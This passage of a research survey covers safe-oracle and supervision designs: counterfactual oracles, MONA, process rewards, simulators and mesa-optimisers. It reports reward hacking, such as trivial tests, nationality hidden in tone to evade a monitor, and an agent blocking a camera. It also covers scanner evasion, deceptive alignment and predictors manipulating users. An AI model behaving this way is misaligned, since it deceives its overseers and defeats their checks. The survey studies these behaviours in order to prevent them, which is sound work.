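Their *counterfactual oracle* receives a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After the oracle answers, a random process decides what happens next. Usually the operators switch it off with a reward of zero and only then read the answer. Occasionally, say once in a hundred questions, the system hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. An automatic checker then waits for the real outcome and scores the answer. The reward is

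*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a proper scoring rule. A persuasive answer earns nothing, because the reward is already fixed at zero whenever people see it. The oracle does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer.

Suppose the bank from the first example has an 8% chance of failing when depositors read no forecast. The counterfactual oracle then answers 8%. Once depositors read this answer, the true probability rises to 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.08, or 12.2%. The published forecast is therefore too low, but it does much less harm than an accurate forecast of 50%.

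Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If the public saw it, a company earned 70% of its undisturbed profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have earned 6 if nobody saw the prediction therefore earned 7.8 after the oracle publicly predicted 6. A self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5. The network learned only from the cases where nobody saw its prediction, and its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the published ones. The problem was a toy one and the network was far too simple to manipulate anyone, so the experiment shows what a network learns from this reward but doesn't test the design against a clever oracle.

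The design suits warnings particularly well. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves. A regulator who wants to know which banks will fail if nobody intervenes can use the counterfactual answer to intervene. It is much less useful to someone who needs to know what will actually happen after publication. (A later section describes how the Scientist AI handles self-fulfilling answers.)

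The oracle learns only from the erased cases, so the automatic checker must be impossible to manipulate and able to find out the truth in those cases. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, someone has to give the treatment in the erased cases too, or the checker cannot reward an accurate answer. If one answer in a hundred is erased, operators also have to ask 100,000 questions to get a thousand training examples.

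Operators also cannot simply ask a second oracle when an erasure hides an answer they need. The first oracle could predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, which would bring back the influence that the erasure was supposed to remove. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses to compute its answer. People then never lose an answer, but the method depends on the imagined world being accurate.

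### Limiting what the oracle can say

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, chooses its answer from a fixed list that people believe to be safe. An answer chosen from 1,000 options carries about 10 bits of information, slightly more than two random letters of the alphabet, which is probably too little to express an argument for letting the oracle out. To allow more general answers, designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter answers.

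For example, an investor could give the oracle a list of companies and ask which one's shares will do best over the next week. If the list has *n* companies and the chosen one finishes in position *r*, the reward is (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1), so the oracle earns 1 for picking the best company and 0 for picking the worst. The reward has to cover only this answer, because an oracle that could also gain from later rewards might give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

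The low-bandwidth oracle can answer some questions that an automatic checker could not score. Suppose a foundation wants to know which research project is most likely to succeed. It can fund the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then base the reward on how much better the oracle's choice turns out. The comparison can be entirely subjective, because people see the answer and can judge the results.

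An oracle's answer can affect the outcome it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it. Whether a bank will fail is a bad question by this standard. If depositors treat the oracle's answer as certain, either "fail" or "survive" has a 95% chance of making itself true. Restricting an oracle to a short list of answers makes it hard for it to persuade people to release it, but even a one-bit answer is enough to cause a bank run.

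Dividing a long answer between several oracles can also be risky. Suppose designers consider messages of up to 5 bits safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so the reply needs 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. This is safe if they can check the first half and reward that oracle before running the second. If they can only check the complete answer, both oracles could get more reward by each sending half of a dangerous message.

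### Asking what would happen under each choice

A forecaster can avoid some self-defeating predictions by saying what would happen under each possible response. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified Covid example in which the government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%. Distancing always works, and without it there are always many cases. Any single probability the forecaster announces will therefore be wrong. But the forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, and this remains true whatever the government does.

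They proved that knowing the cause-and-effect relationships guarantees a correct forecast only if the listed responses cover every way the forecast could affect the outcome. A forecast of the bank's chances with and without a rescue meets this condition if the regulator is its only reader. If depositors read it too, they may withdraw their money whichever option the regulator chooses.

But forecasts of this kind give the oracle a new way to cheat. Hudson illustrates it with an example from Othman and Sandholm, which also fits the bank. Suppose rescue plan A would save the bank with probability 50% and plan B with probability 25%, and the regulator picks whichever plan the oracle rates higher. If the oracle is honest, the regulator picks A and the oracle's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the oracle gives A only 20% and B its true 25%, the regulator picks B, whose outcome is easier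 to predict, and the expected score improves to −0.56. The regulator never tries plan A, so the false forecast goes undetected.

One remedy is to reward the oracle according to how well things turn out for the regulator, which gives it an incentive to help the regulator choose the best plan. Boeken and colleagues showed that if one option is always better than the others by a known margin, adding a small reward for accuracy also makes the forecast for the chosen plan honest. But rewarding outcomes has serious drawbacks for an oracle that is meant to avoid having goals. It brings back the kind of reward that the first section linked to dangerous agents, and it requires people to specify what they value.

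Hudson's alternative is to make predictors compete. Each receives its own score minus the average score of its rivals, and for each plan the regulator believes the most favourable forecast. Suppose two predictors both give plan A 20%. The regulator picks B, and both predictors receive zero. If one switches to the honest 50%, the regulator picks A. The honest predictor's own score is then −0.69 and the other's is −0.92, so after the subtraction the honest one receives about 0.22 and the other about −0.22. A predictor no longer benefits from steering the regulator towards a more predictable plan, because doing so raises both predictors' own scores equally.

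Hudson proved that in equilibrium, when no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecast, the regulator chooses the best plan and every forecast for that plan is honest. Forecasts for rejected plans may still be inaccurate, but the regulator can correct this by sometimes choosing at random among acceptable plans, without risking a terrible one. Hudson also proved that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition, where one predictor's gain is another's loss, can provide the incentive, so developers are unlikely to create it by accident.

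In Hudson's experiments, models predicted the results of eight possible actions, and training deliberately let them earn more reward by influencing which action a simulated user chose. Without competition between forecasts, the models became more accurate about whichever action the user took. Their accuracy across all the actions improved early on but then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy rose and the user's results kept improving. Competition also removed manipulative behaviour that a model had already learned. When the competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same model, competition removed this behaviour faster than training that only took away the opportunity to gain reward from influence.

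These were small artificial environments, and the proofs assume that every predictor has the same information. If one predictor knows more than its rival about how plan B would turn out, it can expect to win whenever the regulator picks B, so it again has a reason to make B look attractive. Hudson leaves a proof for predictors with different information to future work. Competition also works only if the predictors care about nothing but their scores. Two predictors whose scores always add up to zero have no reason to collude over them, but both could benefit from a reward outside the competition, such as the escape that Armstrong and O'Rourke feared.

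## What changes when training rewards the method instead of the result?

The scoring rules in the previous section all compare the oracle's answer with a result, and they can reward the oracle for influencing that result. They also don't work for questions such as what a vaccine will do over thirty years, because the result arrives too late to train on. Judging how the oracle reached its answer avoids the wait and removes much of the reason to influence the result.

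Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for this approach in 2022, writing for Ought, the research organisation that started the AI research assistant Elicit. They described a spectrum of machine learning systems. At the outcome-based end, engineers optimise the whole system for its final result and let the parts do whatever helps. At the process-based end, people divide the task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly. Much ordinary engineering is already process-based. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, although they had no record of similar telescopes to go by.

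Ought's main example was a literature review for someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or harm them. The system first clarifies the question, including the kind of iron, the benefits the person hopes for and how they will decide. It then searches for papers and checks that each study addresses the question, has participants who resemble the person asking, is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis (which pools the results of several studies), and has a low enough risk of bias. It discards any study that fails a check and summarises the rest. If no studies are left, it relaxes the question and searches again.

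Stuhlmüller and Byun admitted that this is far from a great process, but a person can check every part of it. If the system keeps a study of young athletes when the user is 80, that person can see the mistake and correct that step without waiting to see what happens to anyone's health. A system trained on outcomes might instead learn from readers' ratings of finished reviews. If readers prefer confident reviews, it will learn to sound confident, and nobody will know which part of its work went wrong.

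Ought expected companies to have trouble keeping such a system intact. Once a company tracks one overall measure, such as reader satisfaction, it can almost always improve that measure by training all the parts together. The part meant to estimate bias may then produce whatever numbers lead to popular reviews. Drexler's bounded services fall in the middle of Ought's spectrum, because each has a clear role but may learn that role from results.

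### Which steps get the credit

Suppose a system takes *T* steps and receives a reward *r*ₜ after step *t*. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens step *t* according to the sum of that reward and all later ones,

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

continuing to the last step, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Under pure outcome supervision, every reward except the last is zero. If γ is 1, every step then gets the same credit, so a step containing a mistake earns as much as a good one whenever the final answer is right. Process supervision gives each step a score of its own.

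Even when each step is scored separately, an early step can still earn credit for the scores of later ones. Imagine a reviewer that chooses studies and then writes a summary. A checker gives a balanced choice of studies 0.8 and a one-sided choice 0.6. The balanced studies lead to a summary full of caveats, which scores 0.5, while the one-sided studies lead to a clear and exciting summary, which scores 0.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the scores, so the one-sided choice wins by 1.5 to 1.3 even though the checker scored it lower. In *myopic* training, a step earns no credit for what it makes possible later, so the first step earns only its own score and the balanced choice wins by 0.8 to 0.6.

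Whether people score the steps and whether training is myopic are therefore separate choices. The early experiments were mostly about the first.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They trained one version of a language model to imitate solutions written by people. They gave another version five worked examples, then trained it on those of its own solutions that ended in the right number.

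When each model made 96 attempts at a problem and its most common answer was counted, the process-based model got 22.3% of the final answers wrong and the outcome-based model got a similar 23.5% wrong. But when annotators read solutions with correct final answers, they found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the process-based model's solutions and 19.8% of the outcome-based model's. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day, and the model has to work out how many he uses in two days. The outcome-based model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still gave the correct answer, 12.

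Outcome supervision needed one to four tokens (words or pieces of words) of human-written material per question, while the full solutions needed hundreds.

Uesato and colleagues also trained *reward models*, separate models that score solutions. For the process-supervised model, annotators marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, producing 9,856 step labels. The outcome-supervised model learned only whether each solution ended in the right answer. Its judgements of individual steps still matched the annotators' labels 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer.

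This made the outcome-supervised reward model almost as useful as the one that learned from annotators. When Uesato and colleagues trained the imitating model further against each reward model, 3.4% of correct answers contained a faulty step under outcome supervision and 3.8% under process supervision. Disagreements between annotators made both figures uncertain by several percentage points, so the difference is not meaningful. The result may also be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a correct answer. Uesato and colleagues point out that in other fields, bad behaviour can help a system succeed. For example, an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction might manipulate its users into wanting things that are easier to provide.

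*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more human labels. A model generated up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. The process-supervised reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-supervised one and 69.6% for a majority vote.

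The process-supervised model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps that are each 99% likely to be correct give a score of about 0.90. If one step is only 30% likely to be correct and the other nine stay at 99%, the score falls to about 0.27.

The comparison was flawed because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The outcome-supervised model had about ten times as many, and the process-supervised model's solutions were weighted towards convincing wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which their best process-supervised model labelled solutions in place of the annotators, and every new reward model learned from the same solutions. Process supervision worked better at every amount of data tested. They think this is because it shows where a solution went wrong, whereas a wrong final answer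 shows only that there is a mistake somewhere. They also argue that their results are consistent with the DeepMind study, because a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

They called the result a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also worked better. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) added that the method directly trains a model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans". But the main experiment only used reward models to choose between finished solutions. A model that trains against a reward model for a long time has many more chances to find bad steps that the reward model scores highly. So the 78.2% figure is good evidence that step labels help with checking, but weaker evidence that developers can safely use them as a reward.

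### Long plans without long-term rewards

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) addresses the way later rewards reinforce earlier steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (*MONA*, 2025) designed it at Google DeepMind to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*. In reward hacking, a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. In the multi-step kind, no single step is enough to earn the reward. The one-sided literature review is an example, because choosing bad studies earns a reward only when the exciting summary follows.

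MONA trains each action separately. The system acts, and an overseer estimates how much the action improves the prospects of the whole task, without looking at what it actually leads to. Training then strengthens the action according to

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is any immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval. Later rewards add nothing. The process then repeats for the next action.

The system can still learn long plans, because an overseer can approve of a step that only becomes useful later. For example, a literature reviewer could earn approval for putting trial results into a spreadsheet, even though nobody wants the spreadsheet itself. The system doesn't learn preparatory steps whose value only it can see. Farquhar and colleagues proved that, under this objective, an agent choosing an action has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement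 learning agent does. The agent trained on approval still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action it is taking now.

The MONA paper compared MONA with the ordinary method in three artificial environments. Both methods received the same scores at every step and differed only in whether earlier steps also got credit for later scores.

In the first environment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that all had the same correct output. If the task is to recognise prime numbers, for instance, a model can test only primes and then write a program that answers "yes" to everything. The measured reward was high, but the programs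 did badly on good tests the researchers had kept back. MONA earned a lower measured reward but produced better programs. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would find this trick without that instruction.

The second environment involved loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

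With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the text. In one example, it described a Welsh teacher with almost no money left after expenses as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the new text described the same margin as extremely low and needing careful consideration. The monitor penalised almost nothing under either method. To check that the hidden signal affected the decisions, the researchers changed the nationalities while keeping the rest of each application and its correct decision the same. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, but MONA's hardly moved. MONA's score was lower because it followed the rule, and its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality.

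In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, yet the model still hid the information in the tone. They suspect that the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality. The monitor therefore may not have caused the model to hide the signal, although the signal was real and the monitor missed it.

The last environment was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent should push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. Each box in the hole adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. An agent that pushes in one box after 10 moves scores 0.90. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box and then pushes both boxes into the hole, taking 20 moves, scores 1.80. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed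 in one box.

The researchers also varied the quality of the overseer's judgement in this environment. With accurate approval, the agent could do the task while planning just one step at a time. With less reliable approval, it had to look further ahead to succeed, but even when approval was very unreliable, the researchers found a planning distance that was long enough for the task and too short for the hack. This is encouraging, but they calculated the accurate approval from a solution they already knew to be good, which an overseer of a new task would not have.

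### The overseer's foresight

MONA cannot easily teach a system to do something excellent that its overseer doesn't understand. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be excellent. An overseer who judged the move before seeing the rest of the game would not have approved it.

Rewarding the method instead of the result would sacrifice good moves for no benefit in Go, where the rules define winning exactly and a strange move that wins is a good move. When a reward is only an imperfect measure of what people want, a strange action with a high score may be a discovery or a hack, and people may be unable to tell which. Uesato and colleagues similarly recommended outcome supervision where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process supervision elsewhere.

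Farquhar and colleagues reply that an overseer only needs to judge whether a plan's next step looks useful, which is usually easier than inventing the plan. The system could therefore still become superhuman. The overseer could also spend weeks on a judgement during training, or ask a whole research team. But more powerful help can bring the problem back. Suppose the overseer of the loan system sets up a market where traders bet on how well each rewritten application will score. Some traders might notice that an application's tone reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would then approve the rewrite without knowing why it was likely to succeed.

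A version of this problem appeared in an experiment. Researchers passed the rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and used the resulting score as approval, instead of asking a language model to judge the application in advance. The hidden signals returned, even though the training was still myopic. An overseer therefore has to judge whether a step seems sensible, and must not reward it merely because it worked.

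This restriction gives companies a reason not to use MONA. MONA helps most when developers cannot detect the hacks that ordinary training produces, but then they will see only that it performs worse on their own measurements. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for the systems of their time, because they thought people could mostly find and correct those systems' hacks. They suggest it for special cases in which a developer cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and does not trust the monitor to catch them.

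### When every step looks reasonable

People can approve every step of a process and still get a bad result. In the iron review, a checker may see good reasons to reject each of twenty studies, such as a small sample or a short duration. If all twenty found side effects, the final summary will be badly wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that MONA rules this out. MONA doesn't reward the system for rejecting those studies to reach a favourable summary, but the same pattern could still arise by chance or from a habit the model learned elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with an established "character" might pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. They also cite Richard Ngo's earlier warning that a model trained myopically could still learn to optimise for something while it works. A sensible precaution for the literature review would be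 to compare the rejected studies with the accepted ones. That would catch this particular bias, but the designers would have to anticipate the bias to include the check.

The size of the steps also matters, because MONA doesn't prevent a hack that fits into a single step. In the programming environment, the model could read its own tests and write code that returns the expected answers, without any preparation in earlier steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step small enough to evaluate accurately and too small to do unacceptable harm by itself. They expect this to be a serious constraint for very capable systems, because nobody knows how much such a system could do in one step. Even so, imperfect supervision of steps may be better than judging the result, because it is probably easier to mislead someone about a project that took weeks than about one small part of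 it.

### Whether the written steps are the real ones

Process supervision also depends on a language model's written steps reflecting how it reached its answer. Uesato and colleagues warned that most of the reasoning happens inside the neural network, and that the text doesn't necessarily describe it. A checker might therefore approve an explanation that had little to do with how the model produced the answer.

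Ought's approach partly avoids this by passing work between separate components. If the component that writes the summary receives only the list of accepted studies, it cannot use a rejected one. But the loan experiment had this kind of separation too. The model based its decision on the rewritten text, without seeing the original application, but the text carried a meaning that the model used and the monitor didn't detect.

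Training against a monitor can make this worse by teaching an agent to evade the monitor. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by emailing ransomware. A scanner detects and blocks the malicious code. If developers then train the agent on the scanner's warnings, ordinary reinforcement learning may teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no reward unless it makes the action look more useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

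People can sometimes check written reasoning by changing one fact and seeing what happens, as the researchers did with nationality. But the researchers knew which fact to change, and someone checking a long scientific argument may not.

### Why outcome rewards took over

When Farquhar and colleagues published their work, developers of reasoning models already relied heavily on outcome rewards. These models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they learn mainly from problems where a computer can check the result. A program can compare a number with the correct answer or run code against tests millions of times without paying anyone to read the reasoning.

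The Chinese company DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts in its 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether a given step was correct. Automatic labels weren't good enough, and human labels were too expensive to collect on a large scale. The researchers also expected the model to exploit any learned reward model, which they would then have to keep retraining. They still considered process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

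*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes step labels as still a central difficulty and covers several attempts to produce them without annotators. Math-Shepherd asks a model to complete an unfinished solution many times. If six out of eight attempts reach the correct answer, the latest step scores 0.75. PRIME derives rewards for individual steps from labels that only describe final answers.

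These methods score individual steps, but they derive the scores from outcomes. This may do little harm in mathematics, where Uesato and colleagues found that outcome labels and step labels largely agree. In a literature review, however, a one-sided choice of studies would score highly if it tended to produce popular summaries. Farquhar and colleagues exclude Math-Shepherd's kind of feedback from MONA for this reason. A developer can therefore truthfully say that a system learned from "process rewards" even if it lacks the main safety benefit Ought wanted. The same problem affects agents that use tools or browse the internet. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that the correctness of a single action is often unclear in such work, so developers estimate it from the eventual result.

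A learned reward model has faults that a system can exploit, even when the human labels are accurate. *VeriGate* (2026) considers it problematic to use one naively as the main reward, because models can raise their scores without reasoning better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues that rewarding checkable outcomes had removed much of this weakness, and that learned reward models for each step bring it back.

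Some researchers now replace the learned judge with ordinary code. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* checks each step against the kinds of input and output declared for it. If a step should produce a list of dates, the code can reject anything else, but a list of the wrong dates might still pass.

*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) also checks the content. It trains a model to write its reasoning in a fixed format, so that a program can extract each claim and compare it with the rules of the subject or the output of a reliable solver. The reward is a weighted average of the resulting scores. If a chess explanation makes three equally important claims and two are true, the reasoning scores two-thirds. The method doesn't need a language model as a judge during training, so the model being trained can't raise its score by flattering one. The checks show whether the claims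 are true, but not whether the model used them to choose its move.

This works well in subjects such as chess, where a computer can look up or calculate the truth. A program could also check whether a trial of iron supplements was randomised, if the paper states it clearly. But process supervision still needs someone who can judge whether the participants were similar enough to the person asking.

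## Can a system trained only to predict acquire goals?

Myopic training is meant to stop a system from learning to pursue later rewards. Training a model to predict existing text seems to go further, because the model's outputs cannot change that text.

A model trained only to predict could come to behave like an agent in at least three ways. It might imitate people who have goals. It might learn to search for ways to achieve some objective, because searching helps it predict. Or its developers might keep selecting versions whose predictions change the world in convenient ways. Existing models already imitate people with goals, and small experiments have produced the selection effect, but the case for learned search is still mostly theoretical.

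### Imitating people who have goals

Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by a researcher who writes under the name janus, argued that older categories of AI describe GPT models badly. A GPT model doesn't seem to pursue a single goal in everything it writes, but a prompt can make it behave as if it had one. janus called the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. For example, the model will continue a blackmailer's letter with threats and half a bread recipe with the remaining steps. The blackmailer has a goal, and the threats could still harm someone who receives them, but the model has no obvious reason to pursue that goal when it writes the recipe.

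Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, doubted that a capable model could simulate an author and nothing else. What people write depends on what is happening around them, so a good predictor also has to model the rest of the world. They compared training text to footage from a camera pointed at the world, and a prompt to a piece of footage from which the model infers what the world is like and what the camera would show next.

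Users can exploit this by writing prompts that imply an expert author. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it generated text saying that no single solution existed. When they labelled the document a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, it generated an announcement of a full solution. But a prompt can only specify what can be observed, such as a document's text. A user can ask for a document that claims to solve the problem, but cannot specify that the claim is true.

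The most likely author of an impressive document may also be an AI. In 1990, a very strong game of chess most likely came from top human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Suppose a model assigns a 0.1% chance that a deceptive AI will be at large next year and will publish the document a user asks about. If people have a 50% chance of writing that document by then, the chance that the AI wrote it is only about 0.2%. If people have only a 0.1% chance, as they might for a complete solution to AI safety, the AI is as likely an author as they are. The model may then output its prediction of what a deceptive AI would write to manipulate readers. This can be dangerous even if the model isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human doing their best to mimic a malicious superintelligence, who shouldn't be trusted either.

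One proposal is to use prompts that make other powerful AI less likely, such as reports that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. One version asks what safety researchers would write after surviving a nuclear war. These prompts cannot reduce the risk below the model's estimate of the chance that a dangerous AI already exists. Asking only about the near future has a similar limit, because a breakthrough within a few months is even harder to attribute to humans. Without a good remedy, the method is safe mostly when dangerous AI was unlikely to appear anyway.

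The evidence that models do this was thin. GPT-3.5 once ended an article about AI by attributing it to "an AI writer", but its later training may have encouraged that. Hubinger and colleagues also guessed that models of the time didn't predict the future, but produced present-day text with a future date on it. GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles to be fake when they carried dates after 2022, even if it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. It did so erratically, sometimes rejecting an article dated 2050 but accepting it when dated 2100. The worry therefore applies mainly to models that make real forecasts.

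### The characters that chatbots adopt

People now mostly use language models through an assistant character, which developers create with further training (*post-training*) after the model has been trained to predict text (*pretraining*). *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes the persona selection model, a theory by Marks and colleagues. According to this theory, a model learns to simulate many people, fictional characters and AIs during pretraining, and post-training then selects and refines one of them.

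*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains that a model trained on prediction would learn characters because a speaker's values and style persist from one document to the next, so inferring them can make its predictions of the speaker's text more accurate. If post-training then builds the assistant from fragments of many speakers, the assistant may inherit values that nobody intended.

*Story Imprinting* fine-tuned models on third-person stories about people to test whether the assistant shares anything with human characters. For example, the stories might show friendly, helpful characters who talk about crows whenever a certain trigger appears. The characters' traits and habits could transfer to the assistant, even though the stories gave no direct evidence about what kind of character the assistant was.

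A *persona vector* is a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Researchers can strengthen or weaken the trait by shifting the activity along that direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found such directions within the first 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3, a language model. Researchers could still use the same directions to steer the model after post-training.

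Together, these studies are good evidence that pretraining supplies much of the material for the assistant's character. They are weaker evidence about goals, because a model can have a cruel or flattering manner without favouring any particular outcome.

### An optimiser that nobody asked for

A network might also pursue an objective that doesn't belong to any character it is imitating. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching that made it good at keeping water in.

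"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses the term *mesa-optimiser* for a trained network that is itself an optimiser. Its objective may differ from the one its developers used in training. Suppose an agent earns rewards for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and nobody could tell which until it encountered a blue door.

They illustrate why training might favour search with a simple model. Training has a total of *P* units of optimisation to spend on *N* kinds of situation. Giving the network the ability to do *x* units of search costs *f*(*x*), and the rest goes into ready-made rules, which training has to divide among the situations. Each situation therefore receives

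(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and each unit of search ability takes 20. With 10 kinds of situation, using all of *P* for rules provides 100 units of ability in each, while using it all for search provides 50. With 100 kinds, rules provide only 10 units in each, but search still provides 50 because the network can reuse the same search everywhere. The model relies on questionable simplifications, as its inventors say, but it explains why a network might learn rules for noughts and crosses and something closer to search for chess.

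Text from the internet covers a huge variety of situations, which favours networks that learn to search. People who make plans wrote that text, and a network that can reason about their planning might use the same machinery to make its own plans. On the other hand, training improves a network through small adjustments, and a partly formed search algorithm may be useless. A network that must produce each word quickly also has little time to search, although letting it write down its reasoning and read it back would give it more.

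Even if a predictor learned to search, it might do so only to predict. It could search through chess moves to predict a grandmaster's move, then stop when the text turned to cooking. For pure prediction training to produce a dangerous agent, several things would have to be true. Search would have to improve predictions enough to justify the space it takes up in the network, and training would have to reach it by small steps. The search's objective would have to concern something outside the text, such as what readers do, and guide the model's output across many different prompts. That output would also have to match the training text almost as well as honest predictions do, because training penalises any difference.

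That last requirement seems the hardest to meet. An objective could meet it by leading to accurate predictions throughout training and to different behavior later, like the preference for red things. A sufficiently capable network might also predict accurately only to prevent training from changing its objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that a model is relatively unlikely to acquire goals in pretraining because prediction is such a simple objective, but warns that good scores on a prediction task don't guarantee good behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Behaviour alone can't show whether a model is a mesa-optimiser (a trained model that itself performs optimisation), because the term is defined by a model's internal workings. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisers mainly in more advanced systems,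 and thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one. A later section covers LawZero's argument that dangerous predictors are rare.

### Training that rewards influence

A predictor cannot become more accurate by influencing people while its training data are fixed. But many systems make predictions, observe the results and learn from them. A news site that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning what its users like, or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied when training leads a system to change its users in this way in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean changes that an algorithm causes in its own future data. They call an incentive *hidden* if the system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training.

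In the simplest experiment, a program had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for the first number, the second would be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both then gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. If the program always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the first number, its average squared error on that number rises to about 1.25, but its error on the second disappears, so the total falls to about 1.25.

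Programs trained in the ordinary way did not learn to use this opportunity, because each correction depended only on the error in the current round. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a method for tuning how programs learn. It trains many programs side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to predict more than 0.5. The researchers had not changed how they scored predictions, and the programs were far too simple to plan. Selection favoured programs that happened to make their own later rounds easier. Similarly, a regulator who keeps the forecasters with the best records may keep the ones that cause bank runs.

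Another experiment tested myopic reinforcement learning. In each round, a program chose whether to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round, while cooperating earned a full point more in the next. Training counted only the current round, so the program should have learned to defect, but with population-based training it often learned to cooperate.

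Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also led to persistent cooperation in three of five runs, even without a population of programs. The program usually repeated its last move, so it mostly saw cooperation after cooperation, which earned 0, and defection after defection, which lost half a point. It therefore attributed some of the effect of its previous move to its current one. This is a problem for any design that relies on myopia, because developers can set the weight on future rewards to zero and still get behaviour that serves the future.

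One remedy, *context swapping*, moves each program to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another program benefits from its influence. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to almost normal levels in both simple experiments, though small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In a simulated news service, a recommendation program was supposed only to predict clicks. Showing users a type of article always made them more interested in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the program accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Among programs with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way changed users more than equally accurate programs that weren't.

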